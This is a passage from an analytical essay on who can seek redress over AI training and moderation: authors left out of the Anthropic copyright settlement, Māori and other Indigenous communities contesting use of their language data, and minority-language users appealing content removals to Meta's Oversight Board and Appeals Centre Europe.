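Authors without a contract to enforce depend on goodwill. Macmillan has promised to compensate authors whose books missed the settlement because it had not registered them, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Friedman wrote in *Did Your Publisher Fail to Register Copyright for Your Work?* that no other publisher had agreed to do the same. She also wrote that neither the lawyers for the class nor the publishers would have told excluded authors that they had lost anything. The settlement administrator sent notices only to people connected with a listed book. A missing registration therefore made an author less likely to learn about the harm, as well as less likely to be paid.

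A publisher that fails to register some of an author's books can still be paid for the others. One author complained on social media that a publisher had registered only two of five books. The publisher will take half of the payment on those two, and the author will get nothing for the other three.

Self-published writers cannot blame a publisher for failing to register their work. Holloway notes in *Survey Suggests Many Publishers Still Fail to Register Copyright*, a bulletin from the Alliance of Independent Authors, that the registration rule had already kept many otherwise eligible independent writers from being paid. Their best remedy is to register now, but that protects them only against future copying.

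### What an excluded claim is worth

According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections to the settlement came from people outside the class. Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled that they had no standing to object. She reasoned that they had also given nothing up, because the settlement releases only claims about listed books. An author whose book is not on the list can still sue Anthropic for copying it.

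The value of that right depends on registration law. An American work must be registered before its owner can sue for infringement. International copyright treaties stop the United States from imposing this requirement on works from other member countries, so a novelist published only in Italy can sue without registering. Writer Beware's posts describe registration as a condition for any infringement suit in the US, which is too broad. The exemption helps the Italian novelist less than it seems to, though, because the bar on statutory damages and on recovering legal fees also applies to foreign works.

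An American novelist who sold an ebook for $5 in 2019 and never registered it would have to pay for registration, then a filing fee of about $400, to sue Anthropic. Registering now would not make her eligible for statutory damages, because Anthropic copied the book by 2022, before she registered. She could claim only her actual losses and any profit Anthropic made from the copying. Her loss might be a single $5 sale, unless she could prove that Anthropic would have paid for a licence. The profit would be hard to trace, as Anthropic states that it trained none of its commercially released models on either pirate library. She would pay her own lawyer even if she won. The owner of a comparable book on the Works List receives about $3,127 by submitting a claim form.

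Under US law, creators also have to sue within three years, which most courts count from when they discovered the copying or should have discovered it. An author who learned of it from the news in 2025 may have until 2028, but Anthropic could argue that she should have known sooner. She would also have to win the fair use argument in her own case, because Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges and the settlement came before a trial or an appeal.

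Congress set up the Copyright Claims Board for small disputes like hers. It can award up to $7,500 for a work whose owner registered too late for ordinary statutory damages. But the other side may decline to take part, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to, since one award could prompt thousands of similar claims. In a class action on behalf of unregistered books, every owner would need separate proof of loss, a difficulty that the Works List avoided.

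The preserved claims still have some value. A court can order an infringer to destroy copies of an unregistered foreign work, or of an American work that its owner has since registered, even when statutory damages are unavailable. Owners with valuable books and evidence of lost licences might recover substantial sums. For most self-published authors, though, a lawsuit would cost many times what they could hope to win. The judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair to the people it bound, so this doesn't make her reply wrong. But the settlement left the excluded authors about where they were before, with a right that few of them can afford to use.

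In September 2026 the Authors Guild called on publishers to pay authors for works the publishers had failed to register. A class member had appealed on 31 August, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books. Other lawsuits may set stricter conditions. The publishers suing Meta in a proposed class action want to include only books with an ISBN, according to Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?*. Many independent ebooks have only an Amazon number, so their authors would be left out even if they had registered their books on time.

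### Opting out in Europe

European copyright law doesn't require registration, but creators who don't want companies to mine their works have to say so. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which most lawyers read as covering AI training. A rightsholder can forbid this by reserving her rights, and for works online she must do so in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice. She doesn't have to submit proof of ownership first. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting these reservations. Research organisations can mine works under a separate article, whether or not the owner objects.

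The most common tool for opting out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, so in practice a creator needs control of a website. Coatsworth and Marcotte have their own sites and could edit the file. Somebody who publishes stories on a social media platform cannot, and depends on the platform's owner to opt out for her. A notice on her own page doesn't cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere. If a company ignores her reservation and she sues, she will still have to prove her rights.

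Nobody keeps a register of opt-outs, so the best evidence about who uses them comes from surveys of websites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text that developers use to train language models. Robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all the text in C4, but about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Large publishers and news sites evidently opt out far more often than the small sites that make up most of the web. This may be partly because AI companies want their text most, so they have more to lose. But we would also expect this gap if opting out took staff and technical knowledge. The figures cover websites worldwide and count instructions to crawlers, some of which may not be valid reservations under EU law.

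### Who gets to use Content ID

YouTube's Content ID compares every upload with reference copies of music and films that rightsholders supply, so it detects copying that the owner might never notice. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its viewing figures or take the advertising money. To join, applicants must hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that other users often upload, and they must give YouTube evidence of those rights. A singer with four songs would probably not qualify, nor would a musician whose melodies belong to a whole community. They can search for copies themselves and send YouTube a removal request for each one, and some channels have access to a simpler matching tool.

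Google's 2018 report *How Google Fights Piracy* said that more than 9,000 partners used Content ID and that the system handled over 98% of copyright issues on YouTube. All other creators accounted for the remaining 2%. Studios and record companies would also lead a fair count, because they own the material that people copy most. But YouTube's software searches for copies of their work without waiting for a complaint, while creators outside the system have to find each copy themselves. The 2% must therefore understate these creators' share of the copying, though the published figures don't show by how much.

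Content ID can also work against creators who have no access to it, because a partner may claim the money from someone else's video. YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report counted 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes. Most of the undisputed claims were probably correct, but they would also include any wrong claims that uploaders left unchallenged because they did not understand the notice or feared a penalty for objecting.

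## Who can object when AI is trained on a language or knowledge that no one formally owns?

Copyright law does little for an author who never registered her book, but it does recognise her as the owner. Nobody owns a language in that way, or a story that a people has told for three centuries. Copyright protects specific works by their authors for a limited time. A traditional story has no known author, and if it had one, the copyright would almost certainly have expired. Rights in a recording of the story are separate and usually belong to whoever organised the recording, so a broadcaster or a visiting linguist may hold rights in a tape of an elder while her tribe holds none.

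Data protection law covers information about an identifiable person rather than a work. That includes voice recordings, but in New Zealand and the European Union the law generally protects only the living. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has recordings of Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century. Her grandson, Peter-Lucas Jones, runs the station, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Her death ended whatever privacy rights she had in the recordings. *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner wants privacy protection to take account of Māori perspectives on data, but the rights in the statute still belong to individuals.

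Both kinds of law also let individuals decide alone. If a company pays one speaker for her voice, her consent is normally enough, even if her relatives object. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig instead treats information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after rather than own.

### Three harms and where to take them

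A developer may use a community's recordings or texts without consent. The resulting tool may also work badly, for example by writing nonsense that learners then copy. And the community may lose control over who hears a story, how outsiders explain it or which dialect counts as correct. Any of these harms can happen without the others. For example, a developer may build an accurate tool from scraped recordings or a bad one with everyone's consent, and an accurate transcript of a ceremony can reach people who were never supposed to hear it.

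| Harm | Who can receive a complaint now | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | A court, from the owner of a recording; a privacy regulator, from a living speaker | The language itself, the dead, and anyone who cannot show that a developer used her recording |
| Poor or false output | The developer; an incident database, if the error led to an identifiable event | Small errors spread over many users and years |
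| Loss of control over meaning | In most countries nobody | Nearly everything |

New Zealand is a partial exception to the last row. The Waitangi Tribunal hears claims that the government has breached the treaty that Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840. In its 1986 report on one such claim, it recognised te reo Māori, the Māori language, as a taonga (treasure). The next year Parliament made te reo an official language. Kukutai (2024), a scholar of Māori data, writes that the law recognises te reo as a taonga belonging to the Māori people. So a public body can hear a group's grievance about its language without asking who legally owns it. But the Tribunal hears claims only against the state, and most of its findings are recommendations. Māori could complain to it that the government had failed to protect te reo from AI companies, but not about the companies themselves.

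### What happened to Māori speech

Te reo Māori is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text or speech is available for training and testing AI. Te Hiku had built a large archive of recordings in the language by broadcasting since 1990. When Jones wanted to put the archive online, he got permission from the local tribes. He and Keoni Mahelona, the station's technical head, avoided Facebook and YouTube because uploading would have given those companies a licence to use the recordings. They built their own platform instead.

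Te Hiku then wanted software to transcribe the archive, and needed matched speech and text to train it. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe old recordings, but many learners could read a sentence aloud. The station offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most sentences. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who contributed, recalled Te Hiku's promise that it would look after the audio and that the speakers would still own it.

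According to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings to develop translation services. Te Hiku called this "indigenous data theft". Legally, though, the company was only making an offer, which each speaker could turn down. Te Hiku had no right to refuse on everyone's behalf and could only try to persuade speakers to say no.

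OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, without making an offer that anyone could refuse. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its competition. Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), asking where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result to everyone.

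An exchange on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows how little an objector could do. A user proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that Whisper's makers consult Māori and retrain the model without their language. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain it, because the company had scraped the audio from the web and kept the dataset private. He suggested a setting that would stop Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. The model would still keep what it had learned, and everyone who ran a copy would have to apply the setting. Mahelona then wrote that his side wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how the company had obtained it, but did not want access to it.

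Without those answers, neither copyright nor privacy law helped much. Te Hiku may well own rights in its broadcasts, and a living speaker has rights over her voice, but each would first have to show that the recordings were in the dataset. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to control their oral traditions and cultural heritage. But it doesn't directly bind private companies, and it creates no office where Te Hiku could have filed a complaint.

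So Te Hiku built its own tools and checked their output itself. By 2024 it had increased the training data for its speech recognition model from about 400 hours to 5,000, and had cut the share of words the model got wrong from 27% to 10%. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a version the team held back even though its error rate had improved. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", but keep the standard spelling. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of varied Māori speech and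 more than 500 hours of synthetic recordings that mixed the two languages.

The new version's average error rate was good enough for release, but the model garbled the speech of five tribes. The team noticed the fault because its language specialists knew the dialect, and treated it as a reason to stop because Te Hiku answers to those tribes. Speakers who use a model built by someone else can complain about a fault like this, but the developer has no obligation to weigh it against a better average error rate.

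### What the substitutes can enforce

Indigenous groups, lawyers and governments have proposed several ways for a group to have a say without proving that it owns anything. The broadest is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They were meant to complement the FAIR principles, which scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE gives authority over data to peoples as well as individuals, but nobody can bring a case under it. It has force when a funder, archive or university makes it a condition of funding or access, and a company can scrape the web without either.

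Te Hiku Media's community licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku's own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), says that Te Hiku holds the data as guardian rather than owner, and that any benefit must flow back to the data's source. According to Kukutai, the licence for the programming interface that lets other software use Te Hiku's language tools forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori datasets. Under the licence for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, people remain the guardians of the recordings they upload.

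Te Hiku controls the servers, so it can enforce much of this without a court by refusing requests for data or cutting off users who break the terms. It may also be able to sue somebody who has accepted the licence for breach, though the Pulitzer Center article reported doubts about whether the licence was enforceable, and in 2022 no other organisation had yet used it. Willing partners can also set terms by contract. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, published conditions for access to recordings in an announcement involving Te Hiku. They rule out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties agreed, and call for a review of how well the tools handle dialect. None of these terms would have bound OpenAI if it had found its 1,381 hours elsewhere on the web.

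The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) instead bases a user's obligations on where the user is. The lawyers who designed it, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, explain why in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025). Ordinary open licences give a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational the same permission, but only the multinational has the computers to exploit it fully. Under NOODL, users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use a dataset if they credit it and share their adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as money, computing power or training, before they start.

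Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, points out gaps in the licence. China does not fall into the stricter tier, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. The licence has no general ban on commercial use, and it is unclear what a provider could do if a company took the data and gave nothing back. A breach would also be hard to detect, for the same reason that nobody outside OpenAI could check Whisper's sources. Tarkowski counted one dataset under the licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers, but there were already at least two more, both of Cameroonian oral literature. One of them, Mozilla Data Collective's *Mada Narratives* (2026), contains 17 stories and adds its own condition that the data be used only for research.

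Like any open licence, NOODL covers a dataset rather than a language. A company that doesn't want to pay could hire other Dholuo speakers and record them itself.

In May 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them, but it deals with patents. Under the text published by WIPO, anyone applying to patent an invention based on such knowledge must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. Applicants who don't know may name another source, such as a scientific article, and those who know neither may sign a declaration saying so. States may not require their patent offices to check these disclosures. They also may not cancel a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless the applicant intended to defraud.

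If a drug company uses an AI system to search old descriptions of herbal remedies and patents a compound it finds, the treaty could put the source community's name on a public file without requiring the community to register. That would make the community's contribution easier to count, but the company might not know the name. Margo Bagley, a law professor at Emory University, told a meeting in September that AI may make knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace, according to the WHO (2026). A company that trains a speech model on scraped recordings has no duty under the treaty unless it applies for a relevant patent.

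The treaty needs 15 parties to take effect, and by July 2026 it had four (Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru), according to Open AIR (2026), a network that studies innovation in Africa. It would take effect three months after the fifteenth party joins. Four years later, its members must review whether to extend the disclosure rule to other kinds of intellectual property, and consider new technologies. Even if the other eleven parties joined at once, copyright could be discussed in about 2031 at the earliest. WIPO's members are also negotiating over traditional knowledge in general and over cultural expressions such as stories and songs, which is closer to what Te Hiku needs. Open AIR reports that developing countries regret the lack of momentum in those talks, and that members still disagree on whether the result should be binding.

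### Who speaks for the language?

The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes Te Hiku's argument that it is up to Hawaiians to decide whether the language app Duolingo should teach Hawaiian. But Hawaiians may disagree with one another, as Māori have. In 2019 the Māori Language Commission, a public body, worked with Microsoft to add te reo to Microsoft's translation service, according to LocReport's *Microsoft adds Māori to translator* (2019). The Commission promotes the language nationally, while Te Hiku belongs to five tribes in one region, so each had a reasonable claim to speak for te reo.

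The Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru argued in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that no person or tribe owns te reo, and that people who want it to flourish should want everyone to use it everywhere. He was writing about Te Hiku's dispute with Lionbridge, apparently the translation company that had asked for recordings. He praised Te Hiku's work but thought it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. The same post also describes Māori voice recognition as colonisation whoever builds it, and retells a story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a gourd and refuses to give it back.

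Taiuru's objection is strong against anyone who claims a veto over a whole language, but weaker against Te Hiku's control of its own archive, since Te Hiku had the local tribes' permission and made promises to the people it recorded. The objection doesn't excuse OpenAI either. Mahelona had asked only where each recording came from and whether the speakers agreed to its use, and a developer can find that out even if it cannot find one authority for te reo.

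Community control also depends on having an organisation that can exercise it. Te Hiku is a charity with engineers, public funding and decades of local trust. A research institute is the steward of the *Mada Narratives*, and Tarkowski notes that NOODL cannot force a dataset's provider to involve the language community. Under the WIPO treaty, states vote and Indigenous peoples attend as observers. These arrangements remove the need to prove individual ownership, but somebody must still be able to sign for the group, so a community with no recognised body could find them as hard to use as the Anacé found the Brazilian rules on consultation.

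### Can control keep a language out of AI?

Advocates of open data have accused NOODL of restricting access to a shared resource. Omino answers that the communities she consulted are willing to share, but that the present form of openness harms them. But refusing to share can also harm communities. Michael Running Wolf, who builds speech recognition for Indigenous languages in North America, warns that speakers will be shut out of the digital economy if new technologies work only in Western languages. Te Hiku concedes in its own article that communities that withhold knowledge to protect it sometimes keep it from their own people, and so stop passing it on.

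Te reo shows little sign of being excluded from AI tools. Whisper transcribes it and Microsoft translates it, even though Te Hiku's restrictions have kept its archive out of other companies' models. The restrictions may have made those models worse, because the archive holds recordings of native speakers that developers could not easily replace. Te Hiku shares its data on its own terms. A researcher from the Cook Islands used that data as a base and needed only tens of hours of local speech to train a model that was about 70% accurate. Jones and Mahelona also expect to work with large technology companies eventually, since most people will use te reo on a device only if their own phone supports it.

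The danger is greater for a language with a handful of speakers and one archive. Running Wolf and his wife, Caroline, are working on speech recognition for Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast with about a dozen speakers. If the Makah decided against it, a developer could not record other speakers instead, and the language would probably stay out of AI. Caroline Running Wolf said they had not considered the project until they heard what Te Hiku had done.

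## Do speakers of minority languages get less from content moderation appeals?

There is fairly good evidence that complaints from speakers of smaller languages reach a reviewer less often, though most of it compares regions rather than languages. The evidence on whether those complaints fail more often once reviewed is limited, and so far it shows no clear disadvantage. The Punjabi post about the RSS and the Kikuyu comment containing "tugeges" were both restored, but only after the Oversight Board selected them from hundreds of thousands of appeals.

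### From removal to outside review

On Meta's platforms, software handles most of the early steps of moderation. A classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and depending on the score the system leaves the post up, sends it to a person or deletes it. Meta also keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software deletes matching uploads whoever posts them. If the reviewer was wrong, the software repeats the mistake, as happened with a Colombian cartoon about police violence, a case in the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025). The Board asked Meta to recheck any banked item whose removal users often appealed successfully, which is sensible but can only find errors that people appeal.

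Users whose posts Meta removes can usually appeal to the company first, and it receives far more appeals than the Oversight Board, an outside body. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals on all subjects in all of 2024 and issued 65 decisions.

A user needs to know which rule she supposedly broke before she can argue that she didn't. Meta first gave more detailed explanations for hate speech removals to people using Facebook in English, according to the Oversight Board's summary of its first year. By then, Meta had translated its rules into Punjabi and Urdu and promised Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Gujarati versions. The Board said more than 400 million people would gain a version in their own language.

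The reviewer also has to understand the post. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to Chala's summary in *Platform Oversight in Practice* (2026), all four languages had persistent gaps in moderation capacity, consistency of enforcement and the appeals process. Platforms outsource much of the work, and moderators often get posts in dialects or from cultures they know little about. A reviewer from another Arab country may read standard Arabic well and still misunderstand a joke in Moroccan dialect. An appeal won't help much if it goes to someone with the same background.

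The four languages have little in common apart from a shortage of digital resources. Tens of millions of people speak Tamil, while Quechua has far fewer speakers across several Andean countries. A shortage of reviewers can also affect a language from a rich country. After the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, Meta commissioned a report from the advisory body Business for Social Responsibility. The report indicated that Facebook's moderation had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, largely because the company lacked language staff and gave its moderators poor guidance. Limited language skills had also led Meta to leave up antisemitic posts. Meta said it would hire reviewers for more dialects, and it introduced a Hebrew classifier.

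If Meta rejects the appeal, the user can go to the Oversight Board. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also lets users take a platform's decision to a certified dispute settlement body. The two kinds of outside review have different weaknesses.

### Where the appeals come from

Users choose a region when they appeal to the Board. The figures below for 2020–21 come from the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, which covers October 2020 to December 2021, and those for 2024 come from its *2024 Annual Report*. The last column counts the decisions in Chala's study, which covers 2020 to 2025 and groups some countries slightly differently.

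| Region | Share of appeals, 2020–21 | Share of appeals, 2024 | Decisions, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 49.4% | 33% | 23 |
| Europe | 19.8% | 25% | 22 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 14.1% | 12% | 20 |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 9.0% | 14% | 14 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3.7% | 6% | 18 |
| Central and South Asia | 2.4% | 7% | 12 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.7% | 3% | 17 |
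| More than one region | – | – | 21 |

Sub-Saharan Africa's share of appeals nearly doubled, but the number of appeals from the region probably didn't grow. The Board received 1,152,181 cases in the first period, which lasted about 14 months. Sub-Saharan Africa's 1.7% was roughly 16,400 appeals a year, compared with about 16,700 in 2024. Its share rose because appeals from the US and Canada fell from about 480,000 a year to about 184,000. Appeals from Central and South Asia increased from about 23,000 a year to about 39,000. The regional figures are approximate, since the Board estimated the early shares partly from samples and rounded the later ones to whole percentages.

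Appeals per user would be a better measure than shares, but the Board does not give that figure. India has more Facebook and Instagram users than any other country, and with Pakistan and Bangladesh it almost certainly gives Central and South Asia more users than the US and Canada combined. Yet the US and Canada sent about 20 times as many appeals as Central and South Asia in 2020–21 and between four and five times as many in 2024. The gap per user must be larger than that in both periods, though it has clearly narrowed.

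The regional figures don't quite measure language. A Punjabi speaker in Vancouver is counted under the US and Canada, and a Nigerian who posts in English is counted under Sub-Saharan Africa. The figures support a claim about minority languages only to the extent that language helps explain why people in these regions appeal less.

### Does Meta simply remove less in these regions?

Meta may receive fewer appeals there because it removes fewer posts, even if everyone is equally able to complain. People who post rarely, or only to friends, give moderators less to delete. And if a classifier works poorly in a language, it may miss real violations as well as flag harmless posts.

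Lower removal rates probably explain part of the gap in appeals. To explain all of it, the average user in Central and South Asia would have had to lose fewer than a twentieth as many posts in 2020–21 as the average user in the US and Canada. For Arabic at least, there is direct evidence of heavy enforcement. Meta told the Board that "shaheed", which loosely means "martyr", had led to more removals under its rules than any other word. The company had treated the word as praise for terrorism whenever it appeared next to the name of somebody on its list of dangerous individuals. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team measured a 19.5% rise in widely viewed posts that used the word. Yet users in the Middle East and North Africa sent only 6% of appeals in 2024.

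The number of appeals can also rise when appealing gets easier. Appeals to the Board rose by 64% between the second and third quarters of 2021. The Board attributed this mainly to improvements in how people could appeal through Facebook's mobile app, and to its own growing reputation. This explanation is a judgement, because the Board had no figures on whether removals had also risen. But the app changes are a more likely reason for such a large rise within a few months than a sudden increase in moderation mistakes.

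The Board thought that users in Asia, Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Meta's platforms than other users, and suspected that many people outside Europe and North America did not know they could appeal to it. Its view of the problems deserves some weight because it questions Meta about individual cases. But that view was based partly on cases from India and Ethiopia, and the Board prioritized cases from countries where users had reported a lack of human review in their own language. Such cases can confirm that the problem exists but cannot show how common it is.

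Even where the innocent explanation holds, a low number of appeals doesn't mean a low level of harm, because poor moderation in a language could lead to both fewer appeals and more harm. After April 2021, when users could first ask the Board to take down other people's posts, 94% of appeals to it still asked it to restore something. The appeal figures therefore mostly reflect removals that people object to. If Meta's software cannot process a language, it may leave up threats and slurs against the people who speak it, and this will barely show in those figures.

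To settle the question, Meta would have to publish the number of removals in each language, the share that users appealed and the share it reversed. Many removals but few appeals in a language would suggest a barrier to appealing. If removals were rare too, it would be much more likely that speakers simply had little to appeal, at least for wrongful deletion.

### How the Board chooses its cases

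The regional imbalance is much smaller among the cases the Oversight Board decides than among the appeals it receives. According to the Board's *Q3 transparency report*, users sent about 339,000 appeals from July to September 2021. The Board's staff put 50 of them on a longlist, and a committee of Board members cut these to 28 and then sent three, from Canada, Brazil and Ethiopia, to panels for a decision.

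The US and Canada sent 53.9% of that quarter's appeals but accounted for only 14 of the 60 country entries on the longlist (some cases affected more than one country). Sub-Saharan Africa had 10 entries, or one in six, although it sent fewer than one in fifty appeals across 2020–21. The Board did this deliberately because it wanted cases from different regions and wanted to look at places with weak language coverage. Meta, which can also refer cases to the Board, showed no such preference. Of the 47 cases it referred by the end of 2021, 30 concerned content from Europe, the US or Canada, and three concerned Sub-Saharan Africa.

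Endalkachew Chala, an Ethiopian-born communication scholar, looked for the same pattern over a longer period. He counted 147 decisions on the Board's website, treating each published bundle as one. Eighty concerned the Global South, 45 the Global North and 22 both. Seventeen, or nearly 12%, came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which sent 3% of appeals in 2024. Based on each region's share of appeals that year, an appeal from Sub-Saharan Africa was about eight times as likely to lead to a decision as one from the US or Canada. Based on the 2020–21 shares, it was over 20 times as likely.

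So the Board's selection corrected part of the imbalance in the intake, but it did very little for most of the individuals. Even an eightfold higher chance of selection was still tiny, and over 16,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa appealed in 2024 alone. Coverage is also shallow. Chala found references to 65 countries in the decisions, but 41 came up only once or twice, while the United States came up 31 times.

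The stronger argument for selecting cases this way is that a single case can change the rules for everyone. The "shaheed" decision affected millions of users, and the Punjabi case led to a recommendation that Meta translate its rules. Being shortlisted can also be enough to get a mistake fixed. When the Board sent Meta its shortlist, the company reviewed its decisions and conceded that 51 of the first 130 had been wrong. The Board looks for difficult cases, so 39% can't be Meta's general error rate. But each of those users had already lost an appeal inside the company, and most of the wrong decisions would presumably have stood if nobody at the Board had noticed them.

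How much others benefit depends on how widely Meta applies the lesson. At the Board's request, Meta audited its slur lists for 22 countries that held elections in 2024. The audit probably did not cover the list for Kenya, where Meta removed the "tugeges" comment in early 2025, because Kenya had no general election in 2024.

### What happens to the cases the Board hears

Chala also compared outcomes, which tests the separate claim that some groups do worse once their case is heard. He excluded summary decisions, in which Meta reverses itself after the Board raises a case. These are reversals almost by definition (60 out of 61), so they don't show how the Board judges. That left 72 fully reviewed cases in which the Board clearly upheld or overturned Meta. It overturned Meta in 64% of the English-language cases and 73% of the others, a difference that favours languages other than English but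 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). He also found no significant difference between the Global South and elsewhere.

This result is reassuring but weak. The published percentages are consistent with 25 reversals in 39 English cases and 24 in 33 cases in other languages. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reversal rates runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of English to about 30 points against it. Speakers of other languages could therefore be at a serious disadvantage or a serious advantage.

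The language labels are even less reliable, because the Board did not state the language of the content in 75 of the 147 decisions, and Chala counted all of these as English. Of the rest, 18 were in English, 37 in another language and 17 in several. Using the countries involved, he estimated that about 71% of all the cases were multilingual or not in English, with a possible range of 37% to 88%. His "English" group must therefore contain many cases in other languages, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect. He tried other ways of coding the unlabelled cases and still found no significant gap. Even perfect labels would not have shown how speakers of small languages fare, because the study grouped Punjabi and Kikuyu with Spanish and Arabic, the two most common languages after English.

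Chala did find a difference in procedure. About 49% of the English-language cases ended in a summary decision, compared with 28% of the others, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). There are at least two possible explanations, which the data can't separate. Meta may be quicker to admit a mistake in English, where its staff can see at once what the post meant, leaving other users to wait for a full panel. Or the Board may keep its full reviews for cases that raise a new problem, and find more of these outside English. A full review takes longer, but it comes with reasons and recommendations.

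Users may care less about how a decision is overturned than whether it is. When summary decisions are included, Meta's original decision was overturned in roughly 80% of cases in both groups, which is about as close to equal as such small numbers can show. But this applies only to people whose cases the Board had already chosen. Nearly everyone else's appeal ends inside Meta, and Chala had no access to those records. A user who writes in Tamil could do as well as an English speaker before the Board but much worse in the internal appeal that comes first.

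### When the platform supplies nothing

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the dispute settlement bodies that regulators have certified under the DSA. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for individuals. It tries to decide every dispute within its scope, unlike the Oversight Board, which picks a few important cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400, just over half, were eligible. Others fell outside the Centre's remit, which excludes hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, or did not include enough information. The Centre doesn't say how many failed for each reason, so readers can't tell how many people were excluded because they could not describe their case well enough.

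The disputed post can be in most EU languages, but the person complaining has to fill in the form in one of seven of the EU's 24 official languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. A Hungarian who reads none of the seven cannot fill it in, and neither can someone who writes only in Romani, which is not an official EU language.

Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia are all among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head, though none of their official languages appears on the list of forms. Some of the complainants presumably read English well, and in small countries a few determined people can raise the rate a lot. In Slovakia, an organisation called digiQ submitted disputes in bulk. A missing language therefore doesn't stop all disputes from a country, but the people who file them may not be the ones who most need help.

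The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions in the year, and in 72% of them it never saw the content. It asks the platform for the post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. The missing record here is the platform's, since the users had given the Centre all the details that it and the platforms had agreed were necessary. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't locate the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

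In other fields, the person who complains usually bears the burden of a missing document. A default decision puts that burden on the party that kept the file, and those fields could borrow the idea. But users gain much less from a default decision than a win would suggest. The Centre's decisions are not binding, platforms don't reliably report whether they have acted on them, and users write to the Centre every week to complain that the process has failed them. A default decision also doesn't show that the platform was wrong. When the Centre could examine a suspension, it sided with the user only 35% of the time. That figure is too low for suspensions in general if platforms sent the files that supported them, as they may have, but many users who won by default would probably have lost a full review.

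The Centre overturned 59% of platforms' decisions in the 2,907 cases of all kinds where it saw the content. Its published totals are not broken down by language, so they cannot show whether platforms fail to give it Slovak or Lithuanian posts more often than German ones.

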